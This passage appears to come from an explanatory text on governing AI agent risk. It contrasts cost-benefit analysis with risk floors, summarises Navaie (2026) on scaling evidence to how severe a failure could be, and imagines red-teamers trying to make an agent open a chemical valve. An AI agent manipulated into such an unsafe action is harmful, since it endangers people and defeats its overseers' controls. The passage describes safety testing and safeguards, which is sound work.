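In this example, cost-benefit analysis alone would have justified the same purchases. The floor changes the decision when the measure needed to meet it costs more than it saves. If sending updates in stages cost $9 million a year, the firm would pay $1.5 million more than the average saving to avoid bankruptcy. Whether that is worth it depends on who would suffer. The owners might take the chance, but clients who would lose their savings have good reason to insist on the floor. If the firm can't afford any measure that meets the floor, it has to give its agents less access or stop offering the service.

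Failures that kill people need a limit on the risk of death, as in aviation and nuclear power, rather than a minimum capital requirement, which a firm could meet simply by being rich. Such limits are hard to apply to AI. Zamalloa-Chion worries that a required probability would encourage companies to produce fake low numbers backed by clever experiments.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants stronger evidence for a safety claim when the possible failure is more severe or harder to reverse. This evidence would include deliberate attempts to make the system fail and checks by independent researchers. Navaie doesn't propose a numerical target for AI, because developers lack long accident records and their systems keep changing. In a pilot review of ten AI alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited independent verification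 of its main claim.

A company can size its safeguards to the worst plausible failure without inventing a probability for it. It might let an agent draft emails after ordinary tests, but require outside experts to attack the system before the agent can control a chemical valve. If the experts keep finding ways to make the agent open the valve, the company should install a mechanical lock that the agent can't release.
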